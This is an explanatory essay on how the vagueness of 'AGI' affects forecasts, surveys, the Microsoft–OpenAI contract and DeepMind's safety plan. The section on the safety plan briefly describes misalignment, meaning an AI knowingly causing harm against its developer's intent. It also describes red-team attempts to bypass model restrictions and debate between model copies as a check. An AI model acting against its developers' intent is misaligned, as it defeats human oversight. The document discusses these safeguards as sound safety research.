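AI forecasters find the concept of AGI useful because governments, companies and parents want to know roughly when machines will be able to do most of what people do. But a date is of little use if nobody knows what is supposed to happen on it, and some experts have refused to give one for that reason. Pat Hayes, a past president of a leading association of AI researchers, was asked when human-level AI would arrive and replied that he couldn't answer because he didn't accept the notion as meaningful. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) quotes him alongside two other AI scientists who thought the concept badly defined.

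Some forecasters defend the vague concept of AGI, others write conditions to make it precise, and a growing number use a different concept. The attempts to make AGI precise have produced the best evidence that the critics are at least partly right.

### Starting without a definition

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, answered the objection in *What is AGI?* (2013). He argued that people often do useful work on something before they can define it precisely, and gave numbers and self-driving cars as examples. Mathematicians proved theorems about numbers for over two thousand years before anyone defined numbers rigorously.

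This defends research on AGI better than it defends forecasts, because nobody had to predict when numbers would arrive. Self-driving cars are a closer parallel. A 2013 prediction that they would arrive by 2020 was correct if a driverless taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix counts, but wrong if the car has to be able to go anywhere a person can drive.

Muehlhauser did see the need for something more specific. He listed four operational definitions, in what he took to be increasing order of difficulty:

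- the Loebner Prize's $100,000 award, for which a program would probably have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that included sound and pictures;
- the coffee test;
- Ben Goertzel's "robot college student" test, which a robot passes by taking university classes as people do and earning a degree;
- Nils Nilsson's employment test.

He leaned towards the employment test, and suggested making it precise with a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each. He admitted that probably no single person could pass every exam. But he thought that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster.

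The order of difficulty has not held up well. Language models can now do much of the written work for many degrees, while the AGI Society found no direct test of whether GPT-6 Astra could make coffee in a stranger's home. Muehlhauser had expected surprises of this kind. He recalled the statistician I. J. Good's 1976 claim that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of an ultra-intelligent machine. He also admitted that in the 1960s he might have taken a self-driving car like Google's as a sign of AGI, because he wouldn't have thought of mapping almost every road in advance.

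For these reasons, Muehlhauser treated his working definition as temporary and expected to replace it within twenty years. This is sensible for a researcher, but a forecaster who changes definitions has to keep a record of the old one, or nobody will be able to check the old forecast.

### Clear from a distance

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the concept by comparing AGI to a region that is a clear destination from far away but vague on arrival. A family driving from Hamburg to the Alps knows which way to go, even though nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin.

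Nick Bostrom told TRT World that differences between definitions of AGI didn't matter much when it was very far off, but that the details become relevant as it gets closer. He joked that for practical purposes AGI might be whatever level of intelligence OpenAI picks to end its obligations to Microsoft. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, says in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) that the term "AGI" made sense when AI systems only played games such as chess and Go, but means less now that they are fairly general.

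The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that AGI has no exact threshold. Suppose one person would call a machine an AGI once it can do 90% of office tasks, and another would wait for 95%. If machines are improving by a few percentage points a year, the two will disagree about the date by a year or two, which hardly matters in a twenty-year forecast. The comparison also explains why people argue more about the definition now that the machines are better.

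However, it assumes that the definitions are close together compared with the distance still to go. "AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague, and distance doesn't make ambiguity matter less. If a woman in London asks how far it is to Georgia, the answer depends on whether she means the country to the east or the American state to the west, and a more exact map of either won't help her. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* claims that "AGI" is ambiguous in this way. It compares Google DeepMind's levels, the battery of ten human abilities and Chollet's efficiency of learning, and concludes that they are three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

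Even if definitions of AGI measure different quantities, they could all be met at about the same time. A teenager's height and vocabulary, for example, have little to do with each other, but both are close to an adult's by the age of eighteen. Whether the definitions of AGI would be met at about the same time is an empirical question, and the forecasts themselves provide some evidence about the answer.

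### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website that collects and combines people's forecasts of events. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how it comes out. In 2020 the site opened *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and later replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title with "weakly general AI". Another question, about the first "general AI system", has conditions that are harder to meet. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of that question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with the same criteria.

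| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions |
| Knowledge and language | get at least 90% on Winograd schemas | get at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects |
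| Technical skill | match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
| Median forecast, 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

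A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by using common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. Both questions also require a single unified system. For the easier one, the system must be able to do things like explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game, which rules out a package of four specialised programs.

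Neither question requires a machine to remember its users from one day to the next, keep learning for months, do paid work, or find out what needs doing.

Some of the conditions could also exclude a machine for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The easier question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than that, so a model trained on it could get every answer right and still fail. The question also describes its four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, although three quarters of SAT takers fall below the score it requires.

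The criteria are clearer about who decides whether they have been met. The easier question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets its conditions, or when a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it could meet them. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. Greg Brockman's announcement of the AGI era doesn't count, because he didn't mention any of these conditions.

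The medians in the table date from less than six weeks before the launch of Astra. For the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was 2 May 2027 in the middle of 2025. It was 11 April 2028 in a copy stored by Longterm Wiki in the spring of 2026, and 23 August 2028 by July. The forecast moved almost sixteen months later in about a year, even though the models got much better at nearly everything. The median for the harder question hardly moved between March, when Longterm Wiki's copy showed September 2032, and July, when it was October 2032.

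A plausible explanation is that forecasters increasingly doubt that anyone will test a leading model on *Montezuma's Revenge* under these exact rules, or that they expect strict judges. If so, the August 2028 median is partly a forecast of people's interest in a 1984 video game. Operational definitions make it clear what would settle the question, but they often include details that nobody who asked about AGI cared about.

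People who write such criteria can also become dissatisfied with them. In the comments on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, the inventor of one of the definitions it cites calls that definition out of date and offers a new one. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a prediction market on whether the harder question will resolve before a real AGI exists. Its traders put the chance at 76%, though there are so few of them that the number means little. The market's resolution depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system an AGI, so he has to use a vague idea of AGI to check a precise one. It's hard to see what else anyone could use, which is an argument for keeping the vague idea.

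### Tasks and occupations

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from a survey of AI researchers conducted in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. To find out how much the wording affected the answers, the researchers gave different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups.

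One group of 1,714 people considered "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 people considered "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

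Each person supplied three points on a curve, such as the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The median, the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

This is hard to make sense of. If occupations are made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation of labor should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. The forecasts put it 69 years later. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the surveys of 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but offer several possibilities:

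- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The people asked about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.
- People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
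- They may have answered the question about occupations as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction.

The last explanation has some outside support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, even though the survey's wording rules this out. If this misreading can appear in a careful review, some respondents probably made it too.

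Physical work looks like a weaker explanation. When people named an occupation that would be among the last to go, their most common choices were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. They would presumably have named more plumbers and electricians if they had mainly been worried about robots' hands. (AI researchers may also overestimate how hard it is to replace people like themselves.)

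A difference in meaning may not explain the whole gap, because the survey also found that question format alone can double a forecast. Half of the people asked about tasks received probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received years and supplied the probabilities. The definition was identical, but the first half put the 50% point 17 years away and the second half put it 34 years away.

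The survey shows that a date from such a questionnaire may depend as much on the questionnaire's design as on what the researchers know about AI. The 69-year gap therefore doesn't show that two concepts of AGI would be achieved 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues could test this by giving one group the question about occupations without the preliminary list of jobs, and another group the same question with the assumption about science added. If the gap nearly disappeared in either group, it would be mostly a result of the survey's design.

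The gap was smaller in a newer round, but still large at 56 years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the surveys, published its fourth round in September 2026, with medians of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The analysis covered 1,580 people, the response rate was about 10%, and the researchers thought that employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the models of 2025 and 2026.

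Surveys can use the same term but define it differently. An older survey of experts, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. Plotting the two surveys on one chart to show how expert opinion changed would compare answers to different questions.

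### A demanding definition and a loose one

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

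The word "every" makes this definition demanding. A machine that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but was only an average marriage counsellor would not be an AGI. However, a machine could be an AGI without being able to make coffee.

In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

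People who quote "2050" tend to leave out the "if". An overall chance of 50% is 62.5% of 80%, so the panel reaches it when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% in 2050 and the 75% in 2065, or about 2057. (The calculation is rough, because it combines medians from different answers.)

The definition also varies a little. A footnote in the same post says that AGI arrives when a commercial system exceeds *top* human performance on the *vast majority* of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher standard of human performance but requires the system to beat it on fewer tasks. Readers can hardly be blamed for missing which definition a date belongs to when even forecasting specialists give two on one page.

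The institute's question is also about what the panel will *say*. A vote can settle borderline cases without an exact threshold, but people easily mistake a forecast of the vote for a plain probability. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI was closest to a scenario of rapid progress. The institute's report first presented this as an ordinary probability, and the institute restored the original wording after criticism. If everyone on a panel knew for certain that 23% of them would vote for a scenario, their average forecast would be 23%, even though the scenario had no chance of winning the vote.

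A looser definition of AGI gives a much earlier forecast. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer is therefore around 2030, about twenty years earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

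The poll was small, involved different people and took place after the launch of Astra, so the definition can't account for all of those twenty years. Stricter definitions also go with later dates less reliably than one would expect. Doing every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work, sounds harder than beating professionals at office work. Yet the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave 2042 for the first, and the institute's experts gave 2050 for the second.

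These results weaken Irving's comparison, at least as a defence of a single date for AGI. The dates in these surveys range from the present (2026) to 2098. That range is wider than the distance from today to most of the dates in it, so the forecasters don't yet seem to be describing one distant region.

### A median that fits nobody

Mixing two meanings in one forecast can produce a date that is wrong on both. Suppose a pollster asks a large group of experts when AGI will arrive and doesn't define it. Half of them think of a machine that can do most computer work, and the other half think of one that can do every job. These invented figures give the chance that each kind of machine exists by a given year:

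| By the end of | Most computer work | Every job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 2035 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2045 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 2070 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2090 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

The median arrival date is 2035 for the first machine and 2070 for the second. The combined median is 2045, when the first machine will almost certainly have existed for years and the second almost certainly won't exist yet. A ministry that planned for 2045 would be about ten years late for the first machine and twenty-five years early for the second.

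The combined date can also move when nobody has changed their mind about how fast AI will progress. If 60% of the experts used the first meaning, the median would be about 2042, and if only 40% did, it would be about 2053. A newspaper could then report that AI was slowing down, when the only change was that more experts had started to include tasks such as plumbing in their definition.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* raises the same problem. It recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, and expresses moderate confidence that this is an improvement. If the two questions describe the same event and the questionnaire caused the gap between the answers, combining them makes sense, as it does for the two formats that Grace and colleagues combine. If respondents understood the questions differently, the combined forecast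 is like the 2045 in the table. Since nobody knows why the gap exists, it seems safer to publish both curves.

### Forecasters who replaced the term

Some forecasters avoid the vagueness of "AGI" by predicting a kind of AI defined by its effects instead. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

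This definition doesn't require anyone to decide what intelligence is. A collection of narrow systems could qualify if its effects were large enough, while a brilliant machine that nobody used would not. This suits a grant-maker concerned with how AI might affect the world. But effects take time and are hard to recognise while they are happening, and historians still argue about when the Industrial Revolution began. The definition also combines what machines can do with how quickly people adopt them, two things the AI Impacts survey tried to separate.

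The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers to forecast milestones in AI development. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts the arrival of an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

No company is likely to face exactly that choice, so outsiders would have to rely on what managers say they would do. Their answers could depend on cost as well as ability, since a company may want to keep a cheap AI that is slightly worse than its engineers. Even so, managers could answer honestly without a theory of general intelligence, and two who disagreed would be disagreeing about a specific question.

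A fixed milestone also lets readers tell whether forecasters have changed their predictions or their definitions. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's December update, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the first update of 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update reported slightly shorter timelines again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These forecasts have moved back and forth a good deal, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of them. But because the milestone stayed the same, critics can see the changes and ask what evidence caused them.

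Naming a specific milestone also makes disagreements clearer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who discuss timelines are often talking about different things, then specifies his own milestone, an AI that can fully automate AI research. Disagreeing with the AI Futures Project, he puts the chance of this in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Readers should be able to tell by then whose forecast was more accurate.

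The new terms don't entirely remove the vagueness. The AI Futures Project also forecasts superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition leaves open which tasks are cognitive, how many count as "virtually all" and how much better counts as "much better". The term "automated coder" avoids most of this vagueness because it covers only one kind of work. For the same reason, a nurse or a teacher can infer little about their own job from a forecast of automated coding unless they also accept the group's theory that automated coding will speed up AI research, and that faster research will soon produce machines that can do nearly everything else.

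### Is there a milestone at all?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to setting a date for AGI's arrival, however precisely AGI is defined. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was unmistakable when first tested in 1945 and changed military strategy almost at once. They think AI has no comparable threshold. Businesses have to build products around a new capability, reorganise their work and learn what can go wrong, which can take decades. Other businesses therefore can't work out how to plan, or governments how to respond, from a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

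This is a strong argument against treating the arrival of AGI as a single day on which everything changes. It also explains why the announcements of September 2026 gave an insurer or a hospital so little to act on. But dates can still be useful. Engineers who design sea walls want to know when the sea will have risen by half a metre. Nothing special happens at that height, but a wall takes years to build, so they pick a convenient point in a gradual process and plan for it. A government preparing for the automation of office work has a similar need. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that engineers can measure the sea level with a tide gauge, whereas people who forecast AGI don't agree on what to measure.

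Forecasters have a better reply in the case of the automated coder. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe occur mostly when a technology spreads to other industries, but an AI company can use its own coding system as soon as it works. If that system made AI research much faster, the milestone would matter before other industries adopted the technology. That speedup is uncertain, because computing power and the time needed to run experiments would still limit research. Someone could check by comparing how quickly a company's models improve before and after it automates most of its programming. If the pace hardly changed, the automated coder would be one more useful product, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about that milestone as well.

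## A contract and a safety plan that depend on AGI

A forecaster can revise a bad definition of AGI, but two companies can change a signed contract only if both agree, and one of them usually has something to lose. From 2019 to 2026, valuable rights in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI, although nobody had a scientific test for one. Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety also concerns a machine that nobody yet knows how to recognise. Vagueness was a much bigger problem for the contract than for the plan, because a contract needs a verdict that both parties will accept, while people can prepare for a danger without agreeing on exactly when it begins.

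### Four substitutes for a test

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end. This presumably served OpenAI's mission, since giving Microsoft rights to AGI would be hard to reconcile with promising AGI to all of humanity.

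OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That is clear enough for a mission statement, but "most" could be measured by jobs or by wages. Suppose 40 of an economy's 100 workers earn $100,000 each in offices, and the other 60 earn $40,000 each in physical jobs. A machine that outperforms only the office workers can do 40% of the jobs, but 62.5% of the work if wages measure its value. The charter also doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* infers from public reports that, under the 2019 terms, OpenAI itself made the initial decision about whether AGI had been reached. If so, OpenAI stood to gain from deciding that it had.

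Willison quotes a report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn that much from advertising around a mediocre chatbot, and a brilliant machine would earn almost nothing if three competitors sold equally good ones at cost. The definition makes more sense as a contract term, because it protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI could pay its investors. The companies could still disagree about whether OpenAI had met it, since "able to generate" requires a forecast of profits and not just a check of the accounts.

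In October 2025 the companies turned to experts. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent panel would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on AGI under these terms:

- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
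- Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service Azure would be the only one to offer developers access to the models, until AGI.

Microsoft's basic right to use OpenAI's models no longer depended on AGI. It ran until 2032 and included models that OpenAI might build after reaching AGI.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what "AGI" meant. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. A secret definition apparently existed, because a joint statement on Microsoft's blog in February 2026 said the contractual definition hadn't changed.

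The panel would have had no earlier cases to consult, whereas judges applying vague terms such as "reasonable care" can look up how other courts have decided similar cases. Unless the secret definition was very detailed, the panel would also have had to choose between rival meanings of "AGI" before looking at any machine. A panel of economists and a panel of psychologists might well have reached opposite verdicts, so whoever picked the members could have determined the result.

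In April 2026 the companies replaced the panel's verdict with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), a report from July, describes another revision in which Microsoft gave up exclusive access, though the April terms had already included that. The dates don't measure intelligence, but both companies can tell when they have passed. No payment to Microsoft depended on whether Greg Brockman was right when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September.

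Two companies with excellent lawyers spent seven years on the clause and then dropped it, which seems to be good evidence for the critics, but neither company gave an official reason. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes one anonymous person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty and no longer had to fear the AGI clause. But OpenAI also wanted to sell its products through Amazon and other cloud providers, so it might have bargained the clause away even if AGI had been easy to define.

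### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's plan relies on the "Levels of AGI" that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the company proposed in 2023. The scheme rates a system's performance separately from its generality, or breadth, and allows for both narrow and general systems at every level:

| Level | Standard of performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved imaginary blocks |
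| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, which corrects people's writing |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold |

To count as general, a system must reach the standard on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

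Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticise the scheme for having only two degrees of generality and propose five instead. A system that does medicine, law and accounting at expert level but nothing else is hardly narrow, but it isn't general either. Five degrees would describe it better, though somebody would still have to decide which tasks to count.

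*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out DeepMind's safety plan and considers a general system at Level 4, which it renames "Exceptional AGI". This level requires top 1% performance across a wide range of skills, which is far above what most people mean by "human-level". If skill in medicine, law and accounting were unrelated, only one in a million people qualified in all three would be in the top 1% of each. Skills are somewhat related, but nobody is in the top 1% at fifty different professions.

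When the plan came out, however, Google (2025) defined AGI for the public as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which is closer to Level 2. Shah and colleagues also found it plausible that powerful AI systems would exist by 2030. Readers of the announcement could easily have attached that date to the lower standard. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, does this and also turns "plausible" into a prediction.

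### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the non-profit AI Now Institute, responded to the plan by saying that AGI is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the approach could apply to more than one definition of AGI and that a strict definition was "not central to our argument".

The plan gives reasons for this. Different severe harms need different capabilities, so Shah and colleagues say they can't identify one level at which the dangers begin, and they use Level 4 only as an illustration. They also think developers can't wait for conclusive evidence of a severe harm. With most technologies, people can release a product cautiously, see what goes wrong and fix it, but an accident that does great harm to humanity may leave no chance to fix the mistake. Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced a similar problem.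 They worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation before the first test.

Shah and colleagues assume that progress will be roughly continuous, meaning that general AI capabilities won't jump far ahead of increases in computing power and research effort. Progress could be very fast, because AI systems might speed up the research, but continuous progress would still let developers test their precautions on each generation of models and correct them before the next. Because powerful systems might arrive soon, the plan also concentrates on precautions that developers can quickly add to their current methods.

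One way to judge Khlaaf's objection is to cross out "AGI" throughout the plan and see what stops making sense. The part about misuse still makes sense. For example, DeepMind would test whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. If it could, DeepMind would restrict access to the model and ask a team of testers to get past the restrictions. Most of the part about misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, also still makes sense. One proposal is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. This could help whenever a model knows more than the judge, whether or not it is an AGI.

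The assumption of continuity is less secure, because it concerns *general* capabilities, which have to be measured somehow. Suppose an index averages a model's scores on 100 abilities. If one dangerous ability jumps from 0 to 100 while the others stay the same, the index rises by one point. The plan depends on each danger arriving gradually, and a smooth index doesn't show that this will happen. Separate tests for dangerous capabilities would help if developers ran them often enough.

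So Khlaaf is right about AGI as a scientific concept, but her objection undermines the plan's 2030 date more than its precautions. Most of the precautions would be sensible even if nobody ever agreed on what AGI was.

DeepMind researchers later conceded much of her point. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) write that there is no clear framework for measuring such progress, and that this ambiguity could hinder responsible governance. Three of them, Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, had worked on the original levels. The group proposes testing ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, with unpublished tasks that outsiders have checked, and reporting what percentage of people a system beats on each. They admit that several of these faculties lack good tests.

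The new tests would also compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas the levels compare it with skilled adults. The difference is large for uncommon skills. If 1% of adults write software for a living, and they are all better at it than everyone else, the 99th percentile of the general sample is about as good as the worst professional, while the 99th percentile of skilled adults is better than nearly all professionals. A system could therefore reach the 99th percentile on the new tests and still be much less capable than the machine in the safety plan.

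### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

Better tests may not end the argument. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people can disagree about some concepts forever without anyone being confused. For example, one person may think that fair elections matter most to democracy, another equality, and a third the participation of ordinary citizens. All three can accept the same facts about a country and still disagree about how democratic it is.

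In Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to praise what it describes. The concept has several parts that people can rank differently, and it changes as circumstances do. Rival users defend their own use of the concept even though they know others reject it. They look back to an original exemplar that they all respect, and their competition may help them develop what was best in it.

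*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that intelligence has several of these features, but leaves open whether the rival parties share an exemplar. A human being is the obvious candidate for general intelligence, although Shannon Vallor would reject even that. There is no agreed artificial example of AGI to look back to. Some people also don't use "AGI" as praise, because they hope nobody ever builds one.

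So "intelligence" seems to fit Gallie's account fairly well, and "AGI" fits it only in part. Microsoft and OpenAI needed to know who would be paid and for how long, and they could settle that without saying what intelligence is. Their disagreement wasn't the kind Gallie described, because they weren't defending rival ideals of intelligence.

People can also settle some definitions by convention. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Some astronomers still object, but textbooks could adopt the new definition because the union had the authority to hold a vote. No organisation has similar authority over "AGI".

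### Who writes, certifies and revises the definition

The preprint, by J. E. Aguilera Briones of the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, offers a procedure called DAF-AGI for examining such definitions. It gives each one a mark of low, partial or high for five things:

- whether people could test it;
- whether it requires breadth;
- whether it specifies the role of autonomy;
- whether it names a clear standard of comparison;
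- whether it keeps the same meaning over time.

In a separate audit, Aguilera Briones asks who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can check or appeal, and who may revise it. The audit doesn't combine the answers into a total, which avoids having to choose weights. OpenAI's charter definition gets "partial" on all five questions.

To demonstrate the procedure, Aguilera Briones applied it to a claim reconstructed from public debate, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025:

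| Family of definition | Does the claim succeed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | it can | it succeeds if the chosen tasks are broad enough and the systems really do better |
| Economic value | undecided | there is no evidence that AI has replaced labour broadly |
| Levels of AGI | no | the systems are only "Emerging" |
| Ten human abilities | no | they can't store long-term memories, among other weaknesses |
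| Efficient learning | no | the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 solved 24% of the private puzzles |
| No shared definition | no verdict | this position rejects the yes-or-no question |

The claim that AGI has arrived can succeed under only one family of definitions. Definitions based on task performance and those based on the ten abilities can both use a "well-educated adult" as their standard, but the former require a system to beat the adult at a selection of tasks, while the latter require it to match the adult on every ability, including memory. Somebody who claims that AGI has arrived can gain credibility from the stricter standard when the system meets only the looser one.

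The verdicts need updating, especially the one on efficient learning, since later models have done far better on tests of that kind. The method also has a weakness, which is that Aguilera Briones wrote the criteria, selected the definitions, reconstructed the claim and did all the scoring, and admits that nobody knows whether other people would give the same marks. The preprint includes written scoring rules, so this would be easy to check by having ten people score the same definitions independently. If they often disagreed about what counts as "partial", the table of marks would mean little. The questions in the audit would still be useful, because their answers are mostly matters of record.

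The audit shows that Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite their clause when it stopped suiting them, whereas a government that put a company's definition of AGI into its own laws would have no say when the company revised it. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about Latin American countries, which rarely write the definitions and benchmarks they use, and discloses a professional interest in this conclusion because it supports a wider research programme.

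Aguilera Briones designed the criteria for public yes-or-no verdicts, and notes that a definition meant to trigger precautions could reasonably accept some false alarms. The main difference between the contract and the safety plan is how well each can tolerate them. If DeepMind wrongly concluded that a model was dangerous, it would waste some work and delay a product, whereas a wrong verdict from the panel could have moved billions of dollars from one company to the other.

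### Planning without the word

Some planners avoid the term. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told people he found "AGI" increasingly problematic, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* notes that he prefers "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay he described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. A new term with one author is less ambiguous, because people aren't already using it to mean several different things. But "most relevant fields" is about as vague as "most economically valuable work".

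The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a bigger change by taking as its subject "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks. Such systems already exist, so nobody has to announce their arrival, and the report can discuss what they do now and how they might change. DeepMind's plan cites the report for the "evidence dilemma", the problem of choosing precautions before the evidence is clear, so that part of the plan's reasoning evidently doesn't need a concept of AGI.

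A more specific term isn't enough if the people who use it put off defining it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said they want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they plan to "define what that means" when they get there, which would let the company decide what counts as success after it has done the work.

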